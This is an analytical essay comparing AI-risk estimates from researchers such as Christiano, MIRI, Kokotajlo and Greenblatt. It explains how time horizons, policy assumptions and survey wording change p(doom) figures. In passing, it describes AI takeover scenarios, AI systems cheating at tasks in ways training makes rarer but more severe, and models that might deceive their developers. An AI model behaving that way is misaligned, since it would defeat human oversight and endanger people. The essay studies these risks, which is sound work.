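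The choice of time horizon makes little difference for someone who expects superintelligence soon. Greenblatt thinks it could arrive in 2032 or 2033, which leaves about seven years for a takeover before 2040. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will automate all work by 2040, so an estimate from him that stopped in that year would leave out much of whatever risk he sees.

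Similar estimates for a fixed date can also hide a large disagreement. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on the podcast *Doom Debates* that his p(doom) was about 12% and put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A LessWrong commenter who discussed these figures gave 10% for extinction by 2050, but 60% for doom. The two nearly agree about extinction by 2050, but their odds of doom differ by a factor of 11. The commenter must think that most of the possible doom would come after 2050 or leave some people alive.

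People also give dates for different stages of the same disaster. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, distinguishes the time until AI systems have some ability, until humans can no longer change the outcome, until AI systems are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. Years could pass between these stages. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases as euphemisms for extinction, while others mean something much milder.

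In the interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the host introduced Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think it likely that everyone would be dead in a couple of years, but he did think misaligned AI systems would probably be in charge by then unless AI companies slowed down substantially.

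### One year and a lifetime

A low estimate for one year is compatible with a high estimate for all time. A healthy thirty-year-old will almost certainly survive the next 12 months but will eventually die. If the risk of AI takeover were 4% every year, the cumulative risk would reach 50% after 17 years (0.96 to the power of 17 is about 0.5).

Takeover risk probably won't stay constant, though. In September 2026, Christiano estimated the risk of AI takeover at 4% over one year and 15% over three. If there is no takeover in the first year, these estimates imply a risk of about 11.5% over the next two (11/96), or nearly 6% a year, which is about one and a half times the first-year risk.

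A likely reason is that he wasn't sure when the danger would start. If AI takes two years to fully automate AI research, which is within the range Christiano gave, most of the danger comes after the first year. Most people in AI safety seem to expect a similar delay. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a consensus in that community that extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

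The risk could also fall again. In 2023 Christiano thought almost all of the takeover risk would come within ten years of powerful AI, presumably because by then people would have either lost control or found a reliable way to keep it. Repeating the 6% for decades therefore wouldn't give his lifetime estimate.

Combining his three-year estimate from September with his one-year estimate from November, when he said the risk was closer to 10% than to 1%, would also be a mistake. If the one-year risk were 10% and the three-year risk still 15%, the risk in years two and three would be under 3% a year, so the danger would drop sharply after 2027. But he said in his November lectures, reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), that "much of the risk is further out". If he did raise his one-year estimate to 10%, he probably raised his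 three-year estimate too.

### Why 15% is not lower than 22%

In 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% chance of AI takeover, with no calendar deadline. His 2026 estimate of 15% covers only three years, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean he had become less worried.

If he expected very powerful AI to arrive eventually and thought it equally dangerous whenever it came, his 2023 forecasts of its arrival imply that about 3 of those 22 percentage points came from AI arriving by 2030. Between 5 and 6 came from AI arriving in the 2030s, and about 13 from AI arriving after 2040. Some of the takeovers would also happen years after the AI arrived. So the 15% should be compared with about 3%.

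Christiano hasn't given a new estimate with no end date. Such an estimate should be at least 15%, because it would include the next three years, and it could be much higher.

### Arrival times danger

A simple formula separates beliefs about dates from beliefs about alignment:

*Risk of takeover by a date ≈ chance that superintelligence arrives by then × chance of takeover if it arrives*

In November, Christiano estimated that the coming year had about a 10% chance of takeover and about a one in three chance of superintelligence. Dividing the first by the second gives about a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives.

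This calculation has at least two weaknesses. The one in three is based on companies not slowing down, while the 10% seems to include the possibility that they do. If allowing for a slowdown lowered his chance of superintelligence within a year to one in five, the same 10% would imply a 50% chance of takeover. Superintelligence might also arrive within a year but lead to a takeover only later. If a third of the takeovers came that late, the 10% would exclude them, and the 30% should be 45%.

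Other problems lower the answer. AI systems might take over without being superintelligent, and the 10% would include those cases. Christiano's wording was also loose enough to fit his September estimate of 4%, and using 4% would give 12% instead of 30%.

Christiano's remarks about fast development avoid most or all of the mismatch between policies. His estimate of about 50% for the fastest, easiest development, multiplied by one third, gives about 17%. That fits what he told Patel, that the one-year risk at full speed was significantly above 10%. So his estimates are consistent if he thinks superintelligence built in a hurry would take over about half the time.

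### The same view of alignment, with different dates

Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 30% chance of takeover if someone builds superintelligence. Ana thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years, and Ben thinks it has an 8% chance. Ana's estimate of the risk of takeover over those ten years is therefore 24%, and Ben's is 2.4%. A newspaper would probably call Ana a pessimist and Ben an optimist, although they agree about how hard alignment is.

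The difference depends on the period. In this table, both of them expect superintelligence to arrive eventually, but Ana expects it much sooner:

| Period | Ana: superintelligence arrives | Ana: takeover | Ben: superintelligence arrives | Ben: takeover | Ana's risk divided by Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 33% | 10% | 1% | 0.3% | 33 |
| Ten years | 80% | 24% | 8% | 2.4% | 10 |
| By 2100 | 98% | 29% | 90% | 27% | 1.1 |

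Ana and Ben are invented, but Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree in a similar way. In their discussion with Patel, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI research would speed itself up enormously over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both meant a loop in which better AI systems find ways to use a fixed supply of computing power more efficiently, which makes the next systems better still. Erdil didn't think the evidence justified much confidence that this would continue for long. If both men put the chance of takeover after such a speed-up at 30%, the three-year takeover risk from this path would be above 15% for Kokotajlo and between 3% and 6% for Erdil.

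Even over the same time horizon, optimists and pessimists probably wouldn't both put p(doom) at 30%. They also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and about how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. So the time horizon explains only part of the gap.

A person's estimate can move for the same reason. In November, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, then moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Anyone who made the same change would have to raise their estimate of AI takeover by 2028, even if they thought alignment was as hard as before.

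It is less clear how far to move. METR gave a wide range for the speed-up, from 1.3 to 3 times, and Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but still thought such an AI was less likely than not to arrive in 2027.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares give no date

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if superintelligence arrives, the chance of takeover is close to 100%. They don't estimate the chance that it arrives by a given date, which the formula also requires, so their claim gives no risk for 2030 or 2040.

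*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* deliberately leaves out a time horizon. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page of the book's online supplement, distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones. The physicist Leo Szilard could warn the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he couldn't have told it that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares think they are in the same position, and that superintelligence might take another ten years or follow from a breakthrough tomorrow.

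Their main evidence is that forecasters have predicted AI progress badly. In 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. They moved that date to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one that July.

These failures are a good reason to spread one's estimate over many years, but someone very unsure of the date can still give probabilities. Leaving the date out also makes the claim harder to test. If everyone is alive and well in September 2036, that will count against Hubinger's estimate, though only slightly if he meant something near 10%. It won't count against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim unless someone has built superintelligence by then.

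MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* comes closest to giving a date for superintelligence. MIRI's researchers wouldn't be surprised if it arrived in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. Yudkowsky guesses that developers need at most two more innovations as significant as the Transformer. MIRI says there is no sophisticated formal method for calculating a year. The page is undated but quotes remarks from October 2024, so the two years may be nearly over.

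If "surprised" means that MIRI sees a 20% chance of superintelligence taking more than twenty years, then it sees an 80% chance of superintelligence arriving within that time. With a 95% chance of takeover after that, the twenty-year risk would be 76%. The 20% figure is only a guess at what "surprised" means, and the calculation ignores the possibility that governments ban superintelligence, as MIRI wants them to. In 2021, Soares put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at 77%. If he was 95% sure of catastrophe once superintelligence existed, he gave it about an 81% chance of arriving by 2070.

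A short period makes the two sides look closer, because both must allow for the chance that superintelligence won't exist by the end of it. Suppose everyone accepts Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Someone who thinks takeover would then be 50% likely gets a one-year risk of about 17%, and someone who thinks it would be 95% likely gets about 32%. Measured as odds, their estimates differ by a factor of 2.3 for the coming year, compared with a factor of 19 for takeover once superintelligence exists.

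## How assumptions about policy change the gap

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly talk about what will happen if someone builds superintelligence. Christiano usually gives an overall probability, which accounts for the precautions he expects and the chance that people hold back from building it.

Suppose Carla thinks there is a 95% chance of doom if anyone builds superintelligence, and a 50% chance that governments halt its development first. If she assumes a halt would prevent doom, her overall estimate is 47.5% (0.95 × 0.5). That is close to Irving's 50% and to Christiano's 2023 estimate of 46% for a ruined future. Her overall figure alone would make her look like an oversight optimist, although she agrees with Yudkowsky about how dangerous superintelligence is.

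Suppose Dan is sure that nobody will halt the development of superintelligence, and thinks it has a 47.5% chance of ending in doom. He and Carla then have the same p(doom). But if treaty talks collapsed and she lost all hope of a halt, she would have to raise her estimate to 95%, while his would stay the same.

Assuming no doom after a halt is generous, because halts can end. If Carla expected people to build superintelligence after a thirty-year halt, and put the risk of doom from building it then at 20%, her overall estimate would be 57.5%. A halt could also cause harm. In an online argument about Zach Robinson's remarks on the book, one commenter objected that anyone able to control the world's computing power would have enormous leverage, which could make a permanent world dictator more likely. Another replied that each country could enforce the rules inside its own borders, as with treaties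 against nuclear weapons. The first commenter thought AI chips were harder to control than uranium, because so many people and industries use them. Only some people's p(doom) estimates would include such a dictatorship.

Listeners often can't tell whether a speaker is assuming that alignment fails or has already allowed for the chance that it succeeds. When Christiano said in 2021 that a failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, the host of AXRP asked which he meant, and Christiano said he had already allowed for success. If he had put the chance of failure at 40%, a 20% expected loss would mean that failure destroys half of the future's value. A listener who thought he was assuming failure would have concluded that he considered it fairly mild.

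In November 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin introduced Christiano's lectures by talking about reducing the risk from 50%, which he described as the risk without significant additional precautions. But Christiano's "coin flip" assumed the fastest, easiest development, a scenario he didn't expect.

Soares's views show how far apart the two kinds of number can be. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, the interviewer Yascha Mounk recalled that Soares had seemed too pessimistic about the technology but very optimistic that public policy could stop people from building it. Soares also told *Wired* that he expects AI to kill him, so this optimism must have limits. If he thinks that has more than a 50% chance of happening, and that he has a 95% chance of dying if someone builds superintelligence, he must think there is at least about a 53% chance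 that someone builds it in his lifetime.

### What "no effort" means

A commenter on Christiano's 2023 list suggested splitting p(doom) into two questions: how likely doom is if society's response proves inadequate, and how likely governments, companies and everyone else are to respond well enough. The commenter put the first at 95% or more, and thought many other pessimists would too, because building very powerful AI seemed somewhat easier than aligning it. The commenter wasn't optimistic about the second but didn't want to give a number. They found the response to COVID and the race between AI companies discouraging, and some reactions to a recent open letter about AI slightly encouraging.

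Christiano replied that he would give perhaps a 50% chance of takeover with no policy effort to avoid it, and 22% with realistic efforts. He thought companies might solve the problem because they wanted a good product, or because their staff and leaders were modestly concerned.

He then corrected the comparison, because the 50% covered only takeover by AI systems that humans build. That kind of takeover made up 15 points of his 22%, so he expected realistic efforts to remove about 70% of the risk from AI that humans build. If people never made any effort, he thought an eventual takeover was quite likely, perhaps 80–90%, as long as nothing else went wrong first.

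The gap between the commenter and Christiano depends heavily on which of Christiano's figures one uses. The commenter's odds at 95% are about 108 times Christiano's at 15%, 19 times his at 50%, and only two to five times his at 80–90%. So Christiano came fairly close to the pessimists about a world that never tries to prevent takeover. But nobody expects that world, and he warned that the scenario may not make sense.

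Christiano wrote that "no effort" didn't seem like a fully coherent counterfactual. A company that stops its AI from deleting customers' files is doing some alignment work, even if it only wants to sell more subscriptions. To imagine no effort at all, someone has to suppose that companies don't care whether their products work, or decide which improvements count as safety. He also found it hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation. In his hypothetical, police and armies could still buy and use AI to enforce existing laws and win wars, but governments wouldn't pass a lot of new laws against AI.

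A reader doubted that this could work, since many companies would be careless even if some were careful. Christiano thought it was unclear whether a mix of careful and careless companies would lead to a takeover.

The original commenter then explained that the 95% estimate was for a case where whatever people tried wasn't enough for the problem they actually faced, not one where they made "no effort". Only massive intervention would be enough if a small team could secretly build superintelligence in a few months with a few chips, but milder measures might be enough if the problem was easier. The commenter thought people would need a really big miracle to survive an inadequate response.

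If "inadequate" means "not enough to prevent doom", the commenter's 95% is true partly by definition, because only luck could then prevent doom. A much more hopeful person could accept the same 95%. Someone who thought there was a 23% chance of an inadequate response would get an overall risk of about 22%, which is Christiano's estimate for takeover. Readers can infer little from the 95% about how hard alignment is unless the commenter also says how much effort would be adequate.

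Christiano still thought that his 50% and the commenter's 95% reflected a real disagreement, and the commenter's belief that alignment is harder than building the AI supports that view. Christiano said he had very little idea how serious the problem would be. Nobody knew, for example, whether models would learn to deceive their developers, or whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones. He had little sympathy for people who were confident either way about whether the problem would be hard to fix.

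He said that someone who was confident that the problem was real and hard might reasonably double his takeover estimates. That would raise his 22% to 44%, still less than half of 95%.

### How much precautions help

MIRI's estimate of a more than 90% chance of extinction assumes no aggressive near-term policy response, but it doesn't assume that companies close their safety teams or that governments repeal all their rules. Comparing it with Christiano's 50% for no effort therefore understates the gap, giving a factor of at least 9 in odds. Comparing it with his 15% gives a factor of at least 51, which overstates the gap because the 15% also allows for some chance of an aggressive response.

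Neither comparison is exact, but together they show that the sides disagree about how much precautions would reduce the risk. Christiano thought in 2023 that the precautions he expected would prevent most takeovers by human-built AI. MIRI's researchers think that ordinary precautions leave the risk above 90%, so they put nearly all of their hope in stopping AI development.

Ryan Greenblatt also thinks policy matters a great deal. He puts the chance of takeover by 2040 at 35–40% on the path he expects, and gives a figure of 7% for a scenario with strong political will and heavy safety investment. If both figures cover the same outcome and similar periods, the odds are seven to nine times higher on the expected path.

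In August 2026, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that fairly mundane work might be enough. Developers would fix each kind of misbehaviour, check that they had removed its cause rather than hidden it, and publish enough for outsiders to check too. This would be expensive and slow them down, and might need some targeted government intervention. He finds it easy to imagine a manageable situation being "brutally mismanaged in practice", as he thinks COVID was in the US.

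He described one way this could happen. AI systems keep cheating at their tasks, and training makes the incidents rarer but more severe. The US and China both know that nobody has fixed the underlying problem, but they carry on until it is too late because neither wants to fall behind and the arguments about takeover are complicated.

Even if AI-assisted oversight works at first, it may not be enough without policy that allows more time. Greenblatt can imagine companies handing their safety research to honest, wise and hard-working AI systems. Those systems might then report that they can't align their successors in the time available, and that governments need to slow AI development.

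Daniel Kokotajlo separates how much a policy would help from how likely anyone is to adopt it. *AI 2040*, a scenario by his group, the AI Futures Project, describes the US and China agreeing to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In their summary of an interview with him, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments follow the plan. He called this "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but thought every alternative was worse.

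The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo also thinks that under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. If "more likely than not" means 60%, and the chance of the deal is 10%, his overall risk estimate is 55.5% (0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.6). The deal would cut the risk by three quarters, from 60% to 15%, but because it is unlikely to happen, it lowers his overall estimate by only 4.5 percentage points. Someone who saw only the 55.5% could easily conclude that he thinks policy can't do much.

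### Comparing the sides under the same policy

The table groups the estimates by the policy each speaker assumed.

| Policy | Person and date | Outcome and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort to avoid takeover | Christiano, 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans build | About 50% |
| No effort, continued indefinitely | Christiano, 2023 | Eventual takeover, if nothing else goes wrong | Perhaps 80–90% |
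| Fastest, easiest development | Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover, no period | "Something like a coin flip" |
| A race to artificial general intelligence | Tegmark, April 2025 | Loss of control, no period | Above 90% |
| No aggressive near-term response | MIRI's research leadership, 2025 | Extinction, no period | Above 90% |
| Current conditions | Kokotajlo, July 2026 | AI systems turn on people, no period | More likely than not |
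| Whatever the speaker expects | Soares, 2021 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | 77% |
| Whatever the speaker expects | Christiano, 2023 | Takeover, no calendar deadline | 22% |
| Whatever the speaker expects | Greenblatt, August 2026 | Takeover by 2040 | 35–40% |
| Strong political will and heavy safety investment | Greenblatt | Not stated | 7% |
| Verified US–China slowdown until 2040 | Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Total catastrophe | About 15% |

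If people race to build advanced AI, the two sides are clearly far apart. Tegmark puts the probability of losing control at 90% or more and Christiano puts it at 50%, so Tegmark's odds are at least nine times Christiano's. Both estimates refer to AI takeover.

Soares's 77% from 2021 is the pessimists' best estimate of the risk under the policies people actually expect. His odds are about 12 times Christiano's 2023 odds of AI takeover, which is the Christiano outcome closest to what Soares was estimating, since Soares was commenting on a report about power-seeking AI. Both estimates are old, but MIRI's 2025 figure can't replace Soares's because it leaves out the chance of an aggressive response. For example, if MIRI's leaders thought there was a 20% chance of a response that completely removed the danger, and a 90% chance of extinction otherwise, they would put the overall risk of extinction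 at 72%.

Estimates are hard to compare for a long, internationally enforced slowdown. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo have given figures for something like it, but neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have. Soares has said that another 30 years might be enough to solve alignment, which implies that he thinks a well-used delay would make superintelligence less dangerous, but "might" could mean anything from a small chance to a good one.

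### What each side wants from a slowdown

Many oversight optimists now want AI development to slow down. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk assessment they would need to stop later, when stopping matters most. Irving said in mid-2026 that governments should already have stepped in. He suggested they start with defences against biological attacks, hacking and mass persuasion, which any country can build alone. He also wanted short pauses around particularly dangerous training runs, and longer pauses agreed between countries. He thought fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough to decide the matter.

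Company leaders have also come to support a slowdown, at least in public. In September 2026, Elon Musk joined Altman and Amodei in calling for one, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replied that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission. Irving had made much the same point, though he was asking the companies to do more, while Sacks was arguing against government intervention. Amodei thinks the companies would at least need an exemption from competition law, so that regulators didn't treat a joint slowdown as collusion.

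Other proposals are more cautious. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, support preparing for a slowdown in case the risks prove serious, rather than slowing down now, because slower progress could also delay new medicines and other benefits.

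Christiano's urgency comes at least partly from the speed of progress. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he gave a 50% chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress, and that by November he had raised it to about two thirds, based on data he had little confidence in. Someone can raise that estimate, and want a slowdown more than before, without concluding that alignment is harder.

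MIRI wants a ban on developing superintelligence. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that draws on MIRI's research, Aaron Scher proposes a treaty that would ban large-scale AI training, restrict research and set up an international body to monitor compliance. He accepts that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions or by destroying the violator's infrastructure. According to a written proposal for such an agreement, it would delay superintelligence, potentially for decades. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026) also argues for a ban, which it calls the only solution because no technical way of keeping control is in sight.

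Plan A would let AI advance further. Companies could build AI that outperforms top human experts by the mid-2030s, and would then pause. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade on their own, but he thinks a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could plausibly do it in a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe that AI can solve alignment for us, so they would presumably put the risk under Plan A well above 15%. They want governments to stop AI development before it reaches the stage where Kokotajlo hopes AI will help most.

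Like MIRI, Kokotajlo's group is interested in enforcement. It says that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, which countries could declare and inspect. Under the plan, if the deal collapsed, countries would destroy the data centres they had built since signing it, so that nobody could restart the race with far more computing power than before. If alignment still wasn't solved by 2040, the pause could continue.

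People also disagree somewhat about what would go wrong during a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people worry far too much about rivals simply catching up with American companies that pause. Like Christiano, he is more concerned about theft, which would put a careful company in a close race with someone less able to handle AI safely.

### Why the same policy can suit very different probabilities

Suppose a slowdown would reduce anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction by a third. An estimate of 15% would fall by 5 percentage points, or about 400 million lives in expectation in a world of 8 billion people, and an estimate of 95% would fall by about 32 points. People with either estimate would have a strong reason to want the slowdown, even though their odds of extinction differ by a factor of 108.

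They are more likely to disagree about how much to give up for the slowdown. If enforcing it carried a 10% risk of something as bad as extinction, the person at 15% would be better off without the slowdown, while the person at 95% would benefit from it. This helps explain why people who are nearly certain of doom are willing to consider destroying another country's data centres, while many optimists prefer narrower measures.

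People can also want a pause for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he supports a pause. He is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence killing everyone, and is mainly concerned that a handful of companies will control extremely powerful AI and leave the public with little say. He would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligence with its creators' goals, research that oversight optimists consider essential.

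People with similar views of the risk can also disagree about policy. Robinson wrote that most people wouldn't accept even a 0.3% chance of losing everyone they love, but he objected to framing the choice as either stopping AI or speeding it up. One commenter shared his uncertainty about what superintelligence would do, but estimated the danger to be considerably higher and thought his conclusions were wild. Robinson had stressed what AI could do for health and poverty, and the commenter answered that people could have those benefits later, at a much lower risk.

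Long exposure to higher estimates can also make a serious risk seem acceptable. One safety researcher described a plan for developers in a desperate situation, and later admitted to losing sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of AI takeover is. That chance had come to feel "pretty chill" because the researcher's own estimate had once been much higher and many of the people they argued with were far more pessimistic.

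## What happens when both sides answer the same question

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on catastrophic risks, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, even though they were all estimating the same outcome by the same deadline.

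The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, with a second cluster at 50% and above. Even in this worried group, only nine people (15%) said 70% or more. In odds, the highest answer was 361 times the lowest, and the top of the middle half was about six times the bottom.

Different forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive explain little of this spread. The median attendee gave a 50% chance that AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy would exist by 2033. People who expected it sooner gave slightly higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so arrival dates accounted for about 6% of the variation. The risk estimates covered the period up to 2100, which leaves plenty of time for disaster whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2045.

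The question didn't mention AI, so the 25% is not quite a p(doom). One respondent said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One counted a future as disempowerment only if few or none of humanity's values survived. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

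Critics also pointed out that the organisers had chosen whom to invite. One thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. Another listed five camps, including MIRI and the campaigners for a pause, and an attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. If the organisers had invited more people from MIRI, there would probably have been more high estimates.

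### Soares and the optimists fill in the same steps

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI led to a more detailed comparison. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, asked outside reviewers to estimate the probability of each step in his argument. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the answers of 12 reviewers, including two added later.

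The argument has six steps, all with a deadline of 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them.
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use.
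4. Some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the six gives the chance of the whole sequence. Carlsmith's figures come to about 5%. The table compares his figures with those of four reviewers and those of a group of 21 superforecasters later consulted by the forecasting company Good Judgment.

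| Person or group | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment much harder | 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 5. Humanity loses power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
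| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |

Nate Soares had the highest overall estimate of the 12, using a shorter, three-step version of the argument. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he gave an 85% chance that the systems become possible by 2070, a 95% chance that aligning them is much harder than building them, and a 95% chance that they then cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 77%, which he thought was a bit too low.

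About two thirds of the remaining 23% comes from the possibility that nobody can build such systems by 2070. Soares said that most of humanity's chance of survival came from having more time than he expected, and he told Carlsmith he would be much more hopeful if advanced AI arrived after 2070. His figures gave a 90% chance of catastrophe if it arrived before then.

Rohin Shah also did the exercise, before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. In the Alignment Newsletter (2021), he reported an estimate of 3%, but said he had probably set one step too low and would now say about 4%. He was somewhat more hopeful than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but thought the difference between 4% and 5% was tiny compared with how uncertain everyone was. Soares's estimate for the same kind of catastrophe by the same year was 77%, which puts his odds at about 80 times Shah's.

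The disagreements over individual steps aren't always where one would expect. Kokotajlo and Nanda gave similar probabilities that alignment would be difficult (75% and 70%). They differed much more about whether there would be strong incentives to build such systems (90% and 50%) and whether humanity would lose power once things had gone badly wrong (95% and 64%). The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three steps, but much more hopeful about the next two. They put the chance of trillion-dollar damage at 25% and, if that happened, the chance of humanity losing power at only 5%. They seem to have thought AI would probably be hard to align, but people would usually contain the damage.

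Aschenbrenner also expected people to keep control. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021), he argued that a misaligned AI would appear in a world already full of other capable AI systems, which people could use to fight it and to help align it. He wrote that China and Amazon are powerful and not very aligned with everyone else, but that competition keeps them in check. He also thought governments could cut off a rogue system's supply of chips, with missiles if necessary.

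Carlsmith answered that no single human has taken over the world either, and that competition among humans has not helped chimpanzees. If nobody knows how to align such systems, all of them will be misaligned, and people won't control any of the competitors. Aschenbrenner's argument is close to the case for AI-assisted oversight, and Carlsmith's reply points out that it depends on having at least some capable systems that people can trust.

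Aschenbrenner's estimate was about a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expected the technology to arrive later, which accounted for a factor of 2.6, and he said he would have reached about 1.3% with Carlsmith's date. The rest of the difference came from the last two steps. He gave only a 50% chance that a loss of power would be a catastrophe, because he expected many uncontrolled systems to be only subtly misaligned and perhaps to have better values than people. The superforecasters gave 40% for that step. Carlsmith thought it was largely a question of ethics, which forecasting skill doesn't help with.

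Soares and Nanda look further apart when both assume that the systems become possible by 2070. Without that assumption, Soares put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 77% and Nanda put it at 9%, so Soares's odds were about 33 times Nanda's. With it, the estimates rise to 90% and 14%, and Soares's odds are nearly 60 times Nanda's.

The overall figures are less trustworthy than the estimates for each step. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly because he worried that splitting an argument into many steps makes people underestimate the total. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their overall median was 1%. Carlsmith's own high and low estimates were about 40% and 0.1%. The odds differ by a factor of more than 600, so his own range was much wider than the gap between Shah and Soares.

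The 12 reviewers are also a poor guide to how common each view was, because Open Philanthropy had deliberately looked beyond the people who worry most. As a result, half of the reviewers gave 2% or less, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave 0.00002%.

### Bensinger's survey of safety researchers

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He wanted data because he had been arguing with Carlsmith and Shah about what safety researchers believed. Christiano, Hubinger and Shah commented on his wording before he sent it, so the questions didn't reflect only a pessimist's view.

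*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports how likely 44 respondents thought it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons. The median was 20% for humanity not having done enough technical safety research, and 30% for AI systems not having done what the people deploying them intended. The means were about ten points higher.

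Answers differed a lot by employer. On the question about AI not doing what people intended, respondents who said they worked at MIRI had a mean of 80% and a median of 70%. Those at OpenAI had a mean of about 21% and a median of 26%. All respondents who named an employer other than MIRI had a mean of 28% and a median of 26%. Converted to odds, the MIRI median was between six and seven times the median for all other named employers.

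That gap is smaller than the two sides' public statements suggest. Only five people said they worked at MIRI, so their median was the third-highest answer, and at least three of them must have said 70% or less. So in 2021 some MIRI staff were in the middle of the range. Respondents also had to account for the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, whereas the book's claim covers only what happens "if anyone builds it". Some other MIRI staff may have replied without naming their employer.

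Bensinger's survey partly settled his argument with Shah. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading groups would see a more than 10% chance that a failure of technical safety research would ruin much of the future. Of the 19 relevant respondents, 11 (58%) did. Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since he first made the prediction in 2017, but also that he should have been less confident in it.

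Even when the wording is the same, some people's answers would change a lot if they read the question differently. One person gave a 50% chance of AI not doing what people intended, but said a narrower reading would lower this to about 15%. Another gave 96%, counting as unintended any cases where developers didn't care about the outcome but hadn't meant to kill everybody. Without those cases, this person would have said 85%.

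The sample and the form of the question can matter a lot, as a survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett shows. They ran it before Bensinger's survey but published the results soon after his. They asked 75 researchers about existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse. This covers more than either of Bensinger's questions, so the answers should have been higher, but the median was only 10% and the mean 23%. One likely reason is that only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI.

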